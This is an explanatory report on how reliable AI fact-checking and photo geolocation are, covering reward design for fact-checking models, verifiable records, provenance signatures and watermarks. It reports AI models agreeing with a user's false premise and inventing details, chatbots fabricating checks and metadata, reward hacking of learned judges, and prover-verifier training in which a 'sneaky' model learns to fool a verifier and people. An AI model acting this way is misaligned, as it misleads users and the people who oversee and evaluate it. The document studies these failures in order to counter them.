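Unreliable sources are the hardest of these faults to find, because the cited page does contain the claim. An AI answer that accurately quoted a SalamPix caption would pass both the Google study's test and PwC's. The reader has to check who published the page and whether independent evidence supports the claim. Facebook and Reddit were the second and fourth most common of the 5,380 sources in Oumi's test, although a post there can be a valuable original source as well as a rumour. Xu and colleagues found that the credibility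 of sources was largely unrelated to how accurately overviews reported them, so better sources would not solve the problem of misreporting.

### The same photograph, a different question

Investigators expect anyone who repeats their steps to get the same result. WITNESS staff, writing for the Reuters Institute, report that Gemini correctly identified a photograph of a missile strike in Kyiv when they asked a neutral question. They then told it they had read that the picture came from the Los Angeles fires and asked it to confirm. Gemini agreed, called the picture "a very recognisable photo", and invented details about it.

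This was in effect a hint test. Gemini switched its answer to the one the user had suggested and presented the match as something it recognised in the picture. WITNESS describes only one exchange of each kind, so its test cannot show how often Gemini adopts a user's suggestion, or whether it would have changed its answer without the hint. NPR's question about the Ukrainian monastery showed that chatbots do not always accept a false premise.

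A question can also affect which evidence a system uses. WITNESS gave Gemini an edited picture of a shopping centre in Kut, Iraq, with a false timestamp of 15 October 2025. Fire had destroyed the building in July 2025. Asked when the picture was taken, Gemini cited the shadows and the activity in the street as support for the timestamp. It mentioned the fire only when the testers asked whether the picture showed the building as it looked now. A reader could not have told from the first answer that it left out the most important fact.

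A model can contradict itself even when the prompt doesn't suggest an answer. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes work by Iván Arcuschin and colleagues, who compared a model's answers to reversed questions. A model might answer "yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" and give an argument each time. Readers who see only one of the answers have no reason to suspect a contradiction.

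WITNESS staff conclude that nobody can replicate or audit these systems' results. That is true of an answer based only on the model's processing of a picture, but too strong for one that cites outside evidence. If Gemini had supported "Kyiv" with coordinates and a link to a news agency's copy of the photograph, a reader could have confirmed both, even after Gemini changed its answer to Los Angeles.

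An unstable system makes selective evidence easier to produce. Someone who wants to claim that a photograph shows Los Angeles can reword the question until the system agrees, then publish only that answer. Readers can guard against this if they know the exact question and whether the person tried other questions first. They can also suggest the opposite answer to the system and compare the evidence it offers for each. For the Kyiv photograph, a dated copy from a news agency would settle where it was taken, however confidently the system described the fires in Los Angeles.

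## Does training a model on its steps make its fact-checks better?

Developers who want a model to write steps worth checking can try rewarding it for them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program or a person scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Under outcome supervision, the score for a fact-check depends only on the verdict:

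outcome reward = 1 if the verdict is correct, 0 if it is not

Process supervision scores each step and adds up the results:

process reward = score for step 1 + score for step 2 + … + score for the last step

The last step is usually the verdict, so a process reward can include the outcome reward.

Suppose a model searches for the wrong photographer, misreads a caption and answers "refuted", which happens to be correct. Its outcome reward is 1, so training makes the whole attempt more likely, including the misreading. If another model asks good questions and finds the original photograph but then chooses the wrong label, training discourages the good questions too. A single reward at the end doesn't show which steps helped, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. Lucky verdicts are common in fact-checking because there are only a few labels and most claims that fact-checkers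 write about are false, so "refuted" is a good guess even before any search.

An outcome reward sometimes teaches a model nothing. Many developers have a model attempt each problem several times and compare each attempt with the group's average. If all the attempts fail, or all succeed, none is better than the average. For G independent attempts with a success rate of p, the chance of this is p^G + (1 − p)^G. A model that succeeds 5% of the time learns nothing from about 66% of its groups of eight attempts. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) reports that a small model failed every attempt on 82.9% of the problems in a hard maths collection, and still did so on 78.2% after one round of training.

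### What researchers learned from mathematics

Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two kinds of supervision on school word problems in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. A model rewarded only for correct answers got 23.5% of the problems wrong. A model trained to imitate people's worked solutions got 22.3% wrong, nearly the same, although a worked solution takes far more effort to write than an answer.

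The models differed more in their steps. When the final answer was correct, 19.8% of the outcome-trained model's solutions still contained at least one wrong step, compared with 11.4% of the other model's. Both figures are rough because the raters often disagreed about what counted as a mistake. In one problem, a man changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings, and the question is how many masks he uses in two days. The outcome-trained model correctly answered 12, but its reasoning included "there are 2 days in a day".

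*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) made the comparison on MATH, a harder collection of problems. This time process supervision produced clearly better answers as well, and the best model solved 78% of a representative sample. The harder problems, the amount of feedback, or both may explain the difference from the DeepMind result. Lightman and colleagues used 800,000 human judgements of individual steps, while Uesato and colleagues had fewer than 10,000.

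Anyone can mark "3 × 2 = 6" without knowing the rest of the problem, but a search query is neither true nor false, and its quality depends partly on what a different query would have found. Whether an agency's caption is reliable depends on who supplied the picture, as the newsrooms that used SalamPix's photographs discovered. *PRO-Step* (2026) points out that a step based on retrieved text needs two checks, one of its logic and one of whether the text supports it. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) adds that when a system acts in several stages, developers often have to estimate an action's value from the eventual outcome, which brings back the problem that step rewards were supposed to solve.

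Marking each step also misses the steps a model left out. Someone marking BBC Verify's two checks of the Evin Prison clip would probably have passed both, although neither tested whether the clip was fabricated.

### How ProFact rewards a fact-check

In *From Verdict to Process*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) applied step rewards to fact-checking. Their system, ProFact, trains a single language model to check claims from start to finish. The claims come from AVeriTeC, a dataset in which annotators broke real claims into questions and answers.

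| Stage | What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Writes questions about the claim, five at most in the tests | Match with the annotators' questions, from 0 to 1 |
| Search | Searches a fixed store of web pages and answers each question | Match with the annotators' questions and answers, from 0 to 1 |
| Verdict | Chooses supported, refuted, conflicting evidence or not enough evidence | 1 if the label is correct, otherwise 0 |

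Each search returns three items. After the model answers a question, the software clears the search results and keeps only the question and answer. The model then chooses its verdict from the claim and these pairs, much as AVeriTeC's second annotators did. It may still draw on what it learned in earlier training, but it can't rely on a retrieved page that it left out of its answers.

To score the first two stages, a program compares the model's text with the annotators' using METEOR, a measure of word overlap that researchers developed for machine translation. It pairs each of the annotators' items with a different one from the model, choosing the pairs that give the highest total:

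match = total similarity of the best pairs ÷ number of annotators' items

If the annotators wrote two questions and the best pairs score 0.6 and 0.3, the match score is the average, 0.45. An extra question from the model never lowers the match score.

ProFact makes eight attempts at each claim and compares their total rewards:

advantage = (attempt's total − group average) ÷ group's standard deviation

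Suppose all eight attempts reach the correct verdict. If only the verdict is rewarded, every attempt scores 1 and the model learns nothing. With step rewards added, an attempt that earns 0.5 for its questions and 0.4 for its answers totals 1.9, while one that earns 0.3 and 0.2 totals 1.5. If the eight totals average 1.7 with a standard deviation of 0.2, these two attempts have advantages of +1 and −1, so training favours the first.

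ProFact applies the same advantage to every word of an attempt, so training still reinforces a poor question when it is part of a good attempt. The step rewards grade whole attempts more finely but don't assign credit to each step separately.

The researchers then trained each model again without the step rewards and tested both versions on 500 claims. Accuracy is the percentage of correct labels. The combined score also requires the model's evidence to match the annotators' closely enough to meet a cutoff of 0.25.

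| Model | Accuracy, verdict reward only | Accuracy, with step rewards | Combined score, verdict reward only | Combined score, with step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.6 | 68.8 | 34.4 | 47.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.8 | 70.2 | 31.0 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.0 | 69.6 | 39.0 | 46.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.2 | 70.3 | 35.4 | 46.4 |

Step rewards raised accuracy by 3.6 to 7.4 points and the combined score by 7.2 to 17 points. Yang and colleagues also tried GiGPO, a training method that assigns credit more finely within an attempt. Qwen2.5-7B trained with GiGPO had a combined score of only 43.2. They suggest that GiGPO needs different attempts to pass through the same situation, which rarely happens in fact-checking.

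### Where ProFact's gain comes from

Word overlap is a poor measure of whether a step is right. "Hana took the photograph in Gaza City in 2025" and "Hana took the photograph in Gaza City in 2014" differ by one word, but only one is true. "When did the picture first appear online?" and "What is the date of the earliest copy on the web?" are the same question in almost entirely different words.

The combined score uses a similar measure of overlap, so part of its gain may come from training on the test's own metric. With Qwen2.5-7B, the share of correct verdicts that passed the evidence cutoff rose from about 49% without step rewards to 68% with them. If that share had stayed at 49%, the improvement in accuracy would have raised the combined score from 31.0 to only about 34.7. The other 13 points came from evidence that more closely resembled the annotators'.

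The cutoff probably exaggerates this change. The average match for questions and answers rose from 25.7 to 30.4 out of 100, and the cutoff appears to be 25 on the same scale, so a modest change in wording could move many claims above it.

Accuracy doesn't have this flaw, because it counts only labels. The smallest gain, 3.6 points, amounts to 18 claims and could be chance, but all four models improved. It's unclear whether they improved because their steps were rewarded or because the step rewards contained extra human information. The models with step rewards learned from the annotators' questions and answers, while the others learned only from the labels. HerO, an earlier system with a separate component for writing questions, reached 67.8% accuracy with Qwen2.5-7B. ProFact's lead over HerO is 2.4 points, much smaller than its lead over the version without step rewards.

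Neither accuracy nor the combined score measures whether a person can check the steps. Researchers could test this by giving ProFact's questions and answers to a new annotator, as AVeriTeC did with its own, and seeing whether the annotator finds that they support the verdict.

### Rewarding evidence instead of wording

A reward can also depend on which evidence a model chooses. He, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Veri-R1*, trained small models to search a fixed collection up to three times, choose a label and list the passages that support it. Each passage has an identifier, so a program can compare the lists exactly:

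evidence reward = passages on both lists ÷ passages on either list

If two passages are correct and the model cites both plus an irrelevant one, it gets two-thirds of a point. Citing every passage it finds would lower its score, and so would leaving out a correct one.

Veri-R1 also makes the reward for the label depend on the evidence. When a claim is true or false, the correct label earns 2 points if the model cites every correct passage, 1 point if it cites more than half, and nothing otherwise. A model that correctly guesses "refuted" but cites only one of the two correct passages gets no credit for the label.

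Training Qwen2.5-3B on its steps improved its evidence much more than its verdicts. On the FEVER test, its share of correct verdicts rose from 62.8% to 69.6%, while its share of correct verdicts with the right evidence rose from 19.0% to 49.1%. Training the same model to imitate reasoning written by GPT-4o raised the share with the right evidence only to 19.9%. The researchers suggest that the model may have copied the format of the reasoning without learning how to verify a claim.

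Both parts of the reward seem to matter. Without the evidence reward, the model's choice of evidence improved for about 40 training steps and then got worse. Without the condition on the label, the share of Qwen's answers that covered all the correct passages fell sharply after about 60 steps. The researchers took this as a sign that Qwen had found a shortcut.

Even so, the trained model was weak at refuting false claims, the task fact-checkers face most often. On FEVEROUS, another test, it gave the correct label with the right evidence for only 11.2% of false claims, up from zero. It scored 45.2% on claims that the evidence could not settle, but the test's evidence requirements were looser for those.

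Comparing identifiers avoids the problem of paraphrase, but it requires someone to know in advance which passages are correct. On the open web, an AP caption and an early copy found on TinEye might each disprove the same false date, and a reward based on only one of them would penalise a model for finding the other. Veri-R1's claims were also cleaner than most posts, because the researchers kept only those where GPT-4o had found exactly the right label and evidence.

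### Steps that a program can check

In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on chess, where a program can check many of a model's statements. They first taught models to analyse each position in a fixed format, giving candidate moves, captures, likely continuations and the chance of winning. During reinforcement learning, a program extracted these statements and compared them with the rules or with the analysis of Stockfish, a strong chess engine. The reward gave more weight to whichever kind of statement the model was getting wrong most often.

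The researchers also trained the same models with a reward for the move alone. One model, based on Llama, then found the best move 54.1% of the time, up from 21.5%, but it chose the move its own analysis rated highest in only 31.2% of positions, down from 97.8%. With rewards for the checked statements, it found the best move 54.5% of the time and agreed with its own analysis in 98.5% of positions.

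The result was similar on school maths problems. A small Qwen model answered about 76% correctly whether or not its reward checked the steps. Checking the steps raised its share of correct calculations from 65.8% to 90.5%, and the share of final answers that matched the written reasoning from 62.1% to 88.9%.

Better steps barely improved the chess model's answers, unlike ProFact's. A chess model may be able to choose a good move without using its written analysis, whereas ProFact needs its questions to find evidence.

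Developers could check some steps of a fact-check in the same way. A program can test whether a quotation appears on the cited page, whether a file matches its hash, and whether the sun stood at 30 degrees at a given place and time. Developers have no equivalent of Stockfish for deciding whether a witness is honest or whether two photographers worked independently.

### When rewarding the outcome improves the steps

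Training only on outcomes doesn't always damage the steps. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained models this way to judge other models' work. In their method, TIPS, a model is given a finished solution to a maths problem, thinks in writing, marks each step as correct or incorrect, and then decides whether the final answer is right. Its reward depends only on that last decision.

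The models still became much better at marking steps. ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first mistake in a solution or correctly report that there is none. One small Qwen model's score rose from 63.8 to 77.7 out of 100, and another's from 60.3 to 85.2, after training on just 3,200 solutions. GPT-5.4-Instruct scored 79.4 without this training.

This is likely because looking for the mistake is often the easiest way to find out whether a solution is right. Attempts that find the mistake tend to earn the reward, so training also encourages the search for mistakes. The DeepMind study found something similar in 2022. A model that learned to score solutions only from their final answers agreed with people's judgements of the steps 85% of the time, but with its training labels only 77% of the time.

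Fan and colleagues express the condition for this effect as a lower limit on how much the model's written thoughts must reveal about the steps:

information about the steps ≥ initial uncertainty about the outcome − uncertainty from wrong judgements − uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the steps are known

In maths, the last term is small because knowing which steps are correct leaves little doubt about whether the answer is correct. Fact-checking is less suited to this kind of training. If a claim's wording reveals that it is false, the initial uncertainty is low and the model can earn the reward without checking anything. If every recorded step is correct but an important one is missing, as with the Evin clip, knowing that the steps are correct doesn't settle the verdict.

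Results on other tasks fit this explanation. Fan and colleagues tested three models on finding the first mistake in the work of AI agents, which search, use tools and talk to users. Average accuracy rose by only 2.5 to 5.4 points. On HotPotQA, the part of the test closest to fact-checking, questions require facts from several documents, and accuracy changed by +0.8, +0.8 and −3.2 points.

Shortcuts also appeared in maths, where Qwen2.5-7B quickly became better at judging final answers, but its ability to find mistakes peaked early and then declined. The same model gained the most accuracy from ProFact's step rewards. This may be a coincidence, or it may be because a model that easily learns to guess outcomes has more to gain from feedback on its steps.

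TIPS trains a judge, while Kim and colleagues trained models to produce the work themselves, so their results don't conflict. The chess models could do well without sound explanations, but a judge of maths solutions usually has to find the errors. Whether training on steps improves a model's fact-checks depends largely on how easily it can get the verdict right without the evidence.

### Steps that only look right

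When no program can check a step and no annotator has written a reference answer, developers often train a second model to score the step. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) caution that such scores are still proxies for what the developers want. The model being trained can learn to raise its score without doing better work, which researchers call reward hacking.

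Agrawal and colleagues found that when training on maths problems aimed to maximise a learned judge's combined step scores, the scores rose but the share of correct answers stayed flat. The judge was fairly reliable on easier problems, but on harder ones it gave low scores to many correct solutions. Their remedy, VeriGate, uses the judge only when every attempt in a group has failed, and otherwise relies on the known answer. A fact-checking version would need claims with known verdicts, which are scarce for breaking news.

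A judge that reads a fact-check without repeating its searches could easily reward work that only looks careful. Copilot's invented report on the Myanmar photograph looked careful, and a model that learned to write such reports would become more persuasive without becoming more accurate.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried to prevent this by training the judge against deliberate deception. The OpenAI team used school maths problems with known answers and two models, a large "prover" that writes solutions and a much smaller "verifier" that estimates whether they are correct. Training alternates between them:

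1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from earlier rounds.
2. The prover receives instructions to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". In the helpful role it earns most for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that do.
3. The new solutions, including the deceptive ones, go into the verifier's next round of training.

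The aim is a verifier that accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions (completeness) and rejects every incorrect one (soundness). Real models achieve neither perfectly, but over several rounds the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier.

The researchers also gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. When they trained a model only for correct answers, its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and people judged them less accurately and more slowly. When they trained with the game instead, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as training went on. The prover solved more problems than before training but fewer than the model trained only for correctness, a loss of accuracy the researchers call a "legibility tax". They suggest that having one model solve the problem and another write the checkable version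 might reduce this tax.

The verifier had to be weaker than the prover, but not by too much. The method worked with verifiers that had been trained with about a thousandth to a sixtieth of the computing power used to train the prover. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool in later rounds.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not its answer was correct. The verifier became somewhat harder to fool, but people's judgements did not improve significantly. In the main experiment, people also found the sneaky prover's mistakes harder to spot in later rounds. Both results come from pilot studies with design flaws, but they suggest that the known answers are essential and that the same training can make a model better at deceiving people.

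A solution that people can check may not reflect how the model found it. The method also depends on the model being able to put its reasons into words. The researchers give the example of recognising a face, which most people do easily but cannot explain. An impression that the light in a photograph looks artificial is similarly hard to explain, and wording it more clearly would not make it easier to check.

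Fact-checks are also harder to verify than maths solutions, which contain nearly everything a verifier needs. A sneaky prover could quote real pages accurately but leave out the one that reverses the verdict. Gemini's first answer about the shopping centre in Kut did not mention the fire, so a verifier would have needed to run its own searches to find out about it.

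## How can an AI fact-check be recorded so that others can check it cheaply?

A fact-check takes much less work to check when it comes with its searches, the pages they returned and a note of what they failed to find. Without these, a reader has to rerun the searches to find out what the model missed, which means redoing much of the fact-check. Saving them takes little extra work because the AI system's software already handles every query. Readers have less time to spare, so a good record lets them test a step they doubt without redoing the others.

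### The fields of a record

AVeriTeC's format of sub-questions, linked answers and a justification gives readers much of what they need. A record of an AI fact-check should also separate what the software did from what the model wrote about it.

| Field | Who fills it in | How a reader can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-question | Model | Ask whether the answer could change the verdict |
| Exact query or image file, with the tool, its version and the time | Software | Run the search again |
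| Archived page or matching image | Software | Open it |
| Passage that supports the answer | Model chooses it, software copies it from the saved page | Find it on the page and read around it |
| Inference | Model | Judge whether it follows from the passage |
| What the system looked for and didn't find | Software lists the searches, model states what it expected | Try a different search |
| What would overturn the conclusion | Model | Look for it |

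Models that write their own logs sometimes add checks that never took place. In Bellingcat's 2023 test, *Can AI Chatbots Be Used for Geolocation?*, Microsoft's Bing chatbot invented camera settings for a photograph that had no metadata. For an image search, the software should also log the hash of the file it submitted. This would distinguish a reverse image search from a search for a description of the picture.

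If the software copies the passage, the model cannot misquote it but can still choose a misleading one. The record therefore needs the whole saved page, which also protects the reader if the site later changes its text. In *REVERSE*, Rao, Lyu and Zhang (2026) also used saved search results, to keep the evidence the same each time while training a geolocation model. They rewarded the model for choosing where to look in a picture, what to search for and which results to trust.

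The last field should be specific enough that a doubter knows what to look for, such as "a copy of this picture from before 30 October 2024" rather than "new evidence".

### Two records of the Valencia floods

On 30 October 2024 Alberto Saiz photographed people walking through flooded streets in Valencia, Spain, for the Associated Press. The Tow Center included the picture in its test, and CJR describes how Perplexity and Grok each tried to identify it. Perplexity got the place, date and photographer right. In a shortened form of the record, its steps look like this:

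| Sub-question | Evidence | Inference | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which country? | White number plate with black characters and part of a blue EU band | The car's registration is Spanish | The characters follow another country's pattern |
| Which region? | Stucco walls with stone or brick trim | Southern Europe | The same style is common elsewhere |
| Which event? | Muddy brown water, then searches based on the clues | Valencia floods, 30 October 2024 | Another flood fits as well |
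| Who took it? | Searches for photographers who covered the flood | Alberto Saiz, AP | A copy of the picture with another credit |

Grok noticed many of the same clues, but also a person's shirt with "Venice Beach" on it.

| Sub-question | Evidence | Inference | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the writing show? | "Venice Beach" on a shirt | **Wrong step:** the picture shows Venice Beach in California or Venice in Italy | The wearer could be anywhere |
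| Which of the two? | Number plate and architecture | Europe, so Venice in Italy | The plate is from another European country |
| Which event? | Flooded streets | Floods in Venice | A copy of the picture with another location |

Grok read the shirt correctly but wrongly inferred that people wear such shirts only in the place they name. A program that only checked whether the words appeared in the picture would therefore have passed this step. The number plate could have led Grok to Spain, but it made things worse because Grok had already narrowed the choice to two places and used the European clues only to choose between them. A reader who knows number plate formats could test this, since modern Spanish plates have four digits followed by three letters, while Italian ones have two letters, three digits and two letters.

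Perplexity's answer was right, but its record also has a weakness. Brown water and stucco walls fit many floods, and clues in the scene can't show which of the photographers in Valencia took this picture. To confirm the credit, a checker needs a page that contains the photograph. Perplexity got everything right for only this one of the ten pictures, so its method was not dependable.

Google's reverse image search settled the question in one step by finding news articles with the same photograph, many of which credited Saiz. The record would need only the submitted file, a saved copy of one of those articles and the credit. A reader could repeat the search in about a minute, and the result would refute Grok's answer and supply what Perplexity's left out. An AI system should therefore run this search before it interprets clues, and log the result even if the search finds nothing.

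### Clues from unpublished pictures

Reverse image search is much less useful for a picture that someone has just taken and posted. Investigators then have to use clues in the scene, and AI models have become good at suggesting where to look.

In June 2025 Bellingcat tested 20 models on 25 of its staff's holiday photographs and compared them with Google Lens, a reverse image search tool. According to the summary in The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025), a few ChatGPT models did slightly better than Google Lens and the rest did worse. The best model was o4-mini-high.

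Two months later, Bellingcat's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* ranked Google's AI Mode first. GPT-5 did worse than o4-mini-high, the older model it had replaced. One photograph showed a hotel at Noordwijk in the Netherlands with a Ferris wheel behind the dunes. Many of the older models suggested Scheveningen, another Dutch seaside town with a Ferris wheel, while GPT-5's Thinking and Pro modes chose France. Only AI Mode named Noordwijk. The wheel at Scheveningen stands on a pier, so anyone who compared pictures of the two towns could have quickly ruled Scheveningen out.

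Postma and Ramalho (2026), in *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, made Bellingcat's test harder. They gave each model 52 photographs that had never appeared online and asked for a single set of coordinates for each. Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. Several models placed at least 10 of the photographs within a kilometre of the right spot, and the best of them placed more than half within 25 kilometres.

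A circle with a radius of 25 kilometres covers about 1,960 square kilometres, and one with a radius of 1 kilometre covers about 3. Either greatly narrows a worldwide search, but the investigator still has to match the buildings, roads or hills to a particular spot to complete the geolocation.

A common way of scoring these tests comes from GeoGuessr, an online game in which players guess where Google Street View images were taken. It gives a guess that is 500 metres out almost the same score as one that is 5 kilometres out. Postma and Ramalho therefore added a logarithmic score, in which reducing an error from 5 kilometres to 500 metres counts as much as reducing it from 500 kilometres to 50.

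Bellingcat ran the new test partly because of Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), which described AI as approaching "superhuman capabilities" at geolocating outdoor photographs. On 6,000 photographs from Flickr, Anthropic's Mythos Preview had a median error of 37 kilometres without tools, and it placed 23.7% within a kilometre. The best GeoGuessr players have a median error of 151 kilometres, but they saw different pictures and could move around the scene, so the results aren't directly comparable.

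Results are still uneven. In a smaller test, *明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类？* (2026), the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (The Paper) used ten photographs from its journalists' phones. The free version of ChatGPT placed six within a kilometre and had a median error of 0.39 kilometres. Gemini's median error was 259 kilometres, and it mistook a street in Los Angeles for one in Japan, although the journalists had rated that photograph the easiest because it showed a bus stop sign and a landmark. The testers acknowledge that ten photographs with one attempt each are too few to rank the models.

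### When the coordinates are better than the reasons

A model can find the right place and still give poor reasons for it. In *GeoRC*, Talreja, Diao and colleagues (2026) asked three expert GeoGuessr players, including the reigning world champion, to write down which clues led to their guesses, and collected 800 explanations of 500 scenes. The researchers compared the models' explanations with the experts' using an F1 score, which combines the share of a model's points that match the expert's with the share of the expert's points that the model covers.

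| Source of the explanation | Correct country | F1 score, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 90.0% to 97.3% | 56.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.2% | 43.4 |
| GPT-5 | 88.4% | 42.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.8% | 43.7 |
| Llama 3.2 (11B) | 58.4% | 24.0 |
| Model that knew the place but not the picture | Given the answer | 18.1 |

GPT-5 named the right country more often than GPT-4.1, but its explanations were no better. Llama scored only about six points higher than a model that made up clues from the name of the place. The experts themselves scored only 56.7 because they often chose different clues, so a model could also lose points for giving a valid clue that an expert left out. The experts sometimes used a compass, which the models did not have.

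Some of the models' mistakes would be easy to catch in a good record. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a roadside post with an orange reflector as a standard German design and placed the photograph in Germany, but it was taken in Czechia. The experts usually listed several countries where a feature occurs, then used other clues to narrow them down. A model should do the same in the inference field, because a clue that fits five countries is much weaker evidence than one that fits only Germany.

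James Hays, one of the researchers, told Georgia Tech (2026) that he believes the gap arises because models recognise a place from many features at once and then go "hunting for evidence to support that". This would explain why invented details so often fit the right country. If he is right, the coordinates may be the most useful part of an answer, because a reader can compare them with a map without relying on the model's reasons.

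Practitioners use models in much this way. Foeke Postma told CJR that they help him interpret details he might not immediately notice, such as vegetation or building styles. Most of the chatbots in the Tow Center's test read blurred signs in a photograph of a Los Angeles protest, which helped them find exactly where the photographer had stood. Mike Caulfield called the models' reasoning "just a first draft", valuable when it supplies a place or clue to verify. He warned that people without some expertise can't tell good reasoning from invention. A record would help non-experts most when it points to something they can recognise for themselves, such as a sign.

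Eliot Higgins, Bellingcat's founder, compared the change to replacing a hand whisk with an electric one, and added that the cook still has to check the result (quoted in Willison, 2025).

### Systems that produce records

Several research systems already record many of these fields. In the system that Drchal describes for claims with images, a model writes up to ten questions and answers them from sources numbered according to how the system found them. Sources 11 to 19 come from a reverse image search on the first picture, 21 to 29 from a search on the second, and so on, while the rest come from text searches. The model can also mark a question as unanswerable, and it rates its agreement with each possible verdict instead of giving only one.

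The numbering makes it easy to see whether an answer about a photograph rests on an image search. However, the instructions require the model to assume that a similar picture appeared on every page the search returned. Similar pictures can show different places, as with the Tow Center's kitchens in Morocco and Ukraine. The record should therefore show the submitted picture beside the match so that readers can check whether they are the same photograph.

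Wang and colleagues' EviScene agent chooses each search based on what it has yet to establish, and its final report cites the observations behind the verdict. *RW-Post* (2026) divides the work among five AI agents, which plan the check, search for text, search for images, reason about the evidence and write an explanation. This gives readers separate outputs to inspect, but the last agent could still write an explanation that hides a gap in the reasoning. The record should therefore keep the original steps as well as the final explanation.

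For geolocation, *LocationAgent* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lets the model form hypotheses but uses external tools to verify geographic evidence. Geo-Sleuth, an open-source tool tested by 澎湃新闻, extracts metadata and text, runs a reverse image search and ranks possible places. It then compares the picture with satellite and street-level images, and uses shadows, terrain and the skyline. Its particularly full report gives coordinates, a margin of error in kilometres, supporting images and a confidence rating.

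In the test, Geo-Sleuth placed six of the ten photographs within a kilometre, the same number as ChatGPT, with a slightly larger median error of 0.63 kilometres. The journalists found its approach the clearest of the six approaches, but suggested it could go wrong on landscapes with few distinctive features. A supporting image that matches many beaches doesn't identify which one is in the photograph, even if the report displays it beside precise coordinates.

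Searching can also make a wrong guess look better supported. ChatGPT placed a seaside photograph in Chile, citing a government decree that mentioned a pier, promenade and boathouse at Porvenir Bay. The decree showed that the bay had the right kind of structures, but many other bays have them too. The Paper's journalists warned that a system with a wrong candidate location can keep finding material that seems to support it. The search log should therefore include the other places the system considered and why it rejected them.

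People can also assemble a record themselves. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a tool that finds the images on a web page and suggests ways to examine each one, including metadata, signs of AI generation, geolocation and provenance data. It also compares the images with a database of known fakes and warns the user about any match. Others can check a match with little effort if the record links to the earlier fact-check.

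### What signatures and watermarks prove

This tool looks for provenance data that follows the C2PA standard, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A camera or editing program that supports C2PA attaches statements to a file about its origin and any edits. It also adds a hash of the content and signs everything with a secret key. Anyone can recompute the hash and use the signer's public certificate to check the signature.

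A valid signature proves that someone with the key signed those statements and that nobody has altered the signed content since. If the reader trusts the signer, this can be strong evidence. It doesn't prove that the statements are true, because a camera's clock may be wrong, or someone may have stolen the key. It also doesn't prove that the scene is what the caption claims. A photograph of actors, or of a screen showing an AI-generated picture, can have a valid signature too.

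A missing signature proves very little, because many cameras don't add one, platforms often remove the data on upload, and a screenshot creates a new file without the original's signature. An invalid signature is more informative because it shows that the file and the signed data no longer match, but the cause may be a harmless change by software that doesn't support the standard.

SynthID puts the mark in the image itself. Google's AI tools make tiny changes to the pixels that people can't see but Google's detector can recognise. A reliable detection shows that one of these tools made or edited at least part of the picture, but not whether the edit changed anything important. Someone might have used AI only to remove dust from a scan.

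If the detector finds nothing, the picture may still come from another company's generator, or resizing and compression may have damaged the mark. Suppose 20% of the fakes in circulation come from Google's tools and the detector recognises 90% of those. It will then find a mark in only 18% of all fakes. If it wrongly finds one in 0.1% of real pictures, the two possible results have very different values:

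- A detected mark is 180 times as likely for a fake as for a real picture (18% ÷ 0.1%).
- A missing mark is about 0.82 times as likely for a fake as for a real picture (82% ÷ 99.9%).

If half the pictures are fake, a missing watermark lowers the chance that any one picture is fake only from 50% to about 45%. These figures are invented, but any watermark that covers only some generators has the same limitation.

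The record should give the detector's result (positive, negative or unavailable), the detector's version and the date of the check. SynthID checks of the White House's picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong gave opposite results, so a reader needs to know which check produced a result.

### Choosing which steps to check

Even a clear record takes time to check, and many readers will test only a few steps. If exactly one step is wrong and the reader chooses steps at random, then:

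chance of checking the wrong step = steps checked ÷ total steps

If one step in a ten-step record is wrong and the reader checks three steps at random, the chance of finding the error is 30%. The reader would have to check nine steps to raise that chance to 90%. If two steps are wrong, checking three gives a 53% chance of finding at least one of them.

Random checks are more useful for judging a system over many answers. Suppose an auditor has ten records, each with ten steps, one of them wrong, and checks three random steps in each record. The chance of finding at least one error is about 97% (1 − 0.7^10). A newsroom could use this method to decide whether to adopt a system, but it is a poor way to decide whether to publish one photograph.

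The record of a single answer should show which steps the conclusion depends on. In Perplexity's record, the architecture adds little evidence once the number plate has pointed to Spain. The photographer's name depends almost entirely on finding the picture with its credit, so a reader who wants to know who took it should check that step first. If a conclusion depends on three of ten steps, a reader who checks those three carefully will catch any recorded error that could overturn it.

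The software could test which steps matter by deleting one step's answer at a time and asking the model for a new verdict from what remains. If the verdict changes, the step matters. A record with ten steps would need ten extra verdicts, but no new searches. The model shouldn't decide which steps matter without such a test, because it might highlight the ones that are easiest to defend.

The test can miss two steps that each support the conclusion on their own, because deleting either one changes nothing. To catch them, the software would also have to try deleting pairs, and ten steps make 45 pairs. If the verdict stays the same even after the software deletes every step, the model may be relying on memory or on the wording of the claim, and the steps may not have affected the verdict. The test also can't reveal a step missing from the record, such as a check for AI generation in the case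 of the Evin Prison clip.

### What automated checkers add

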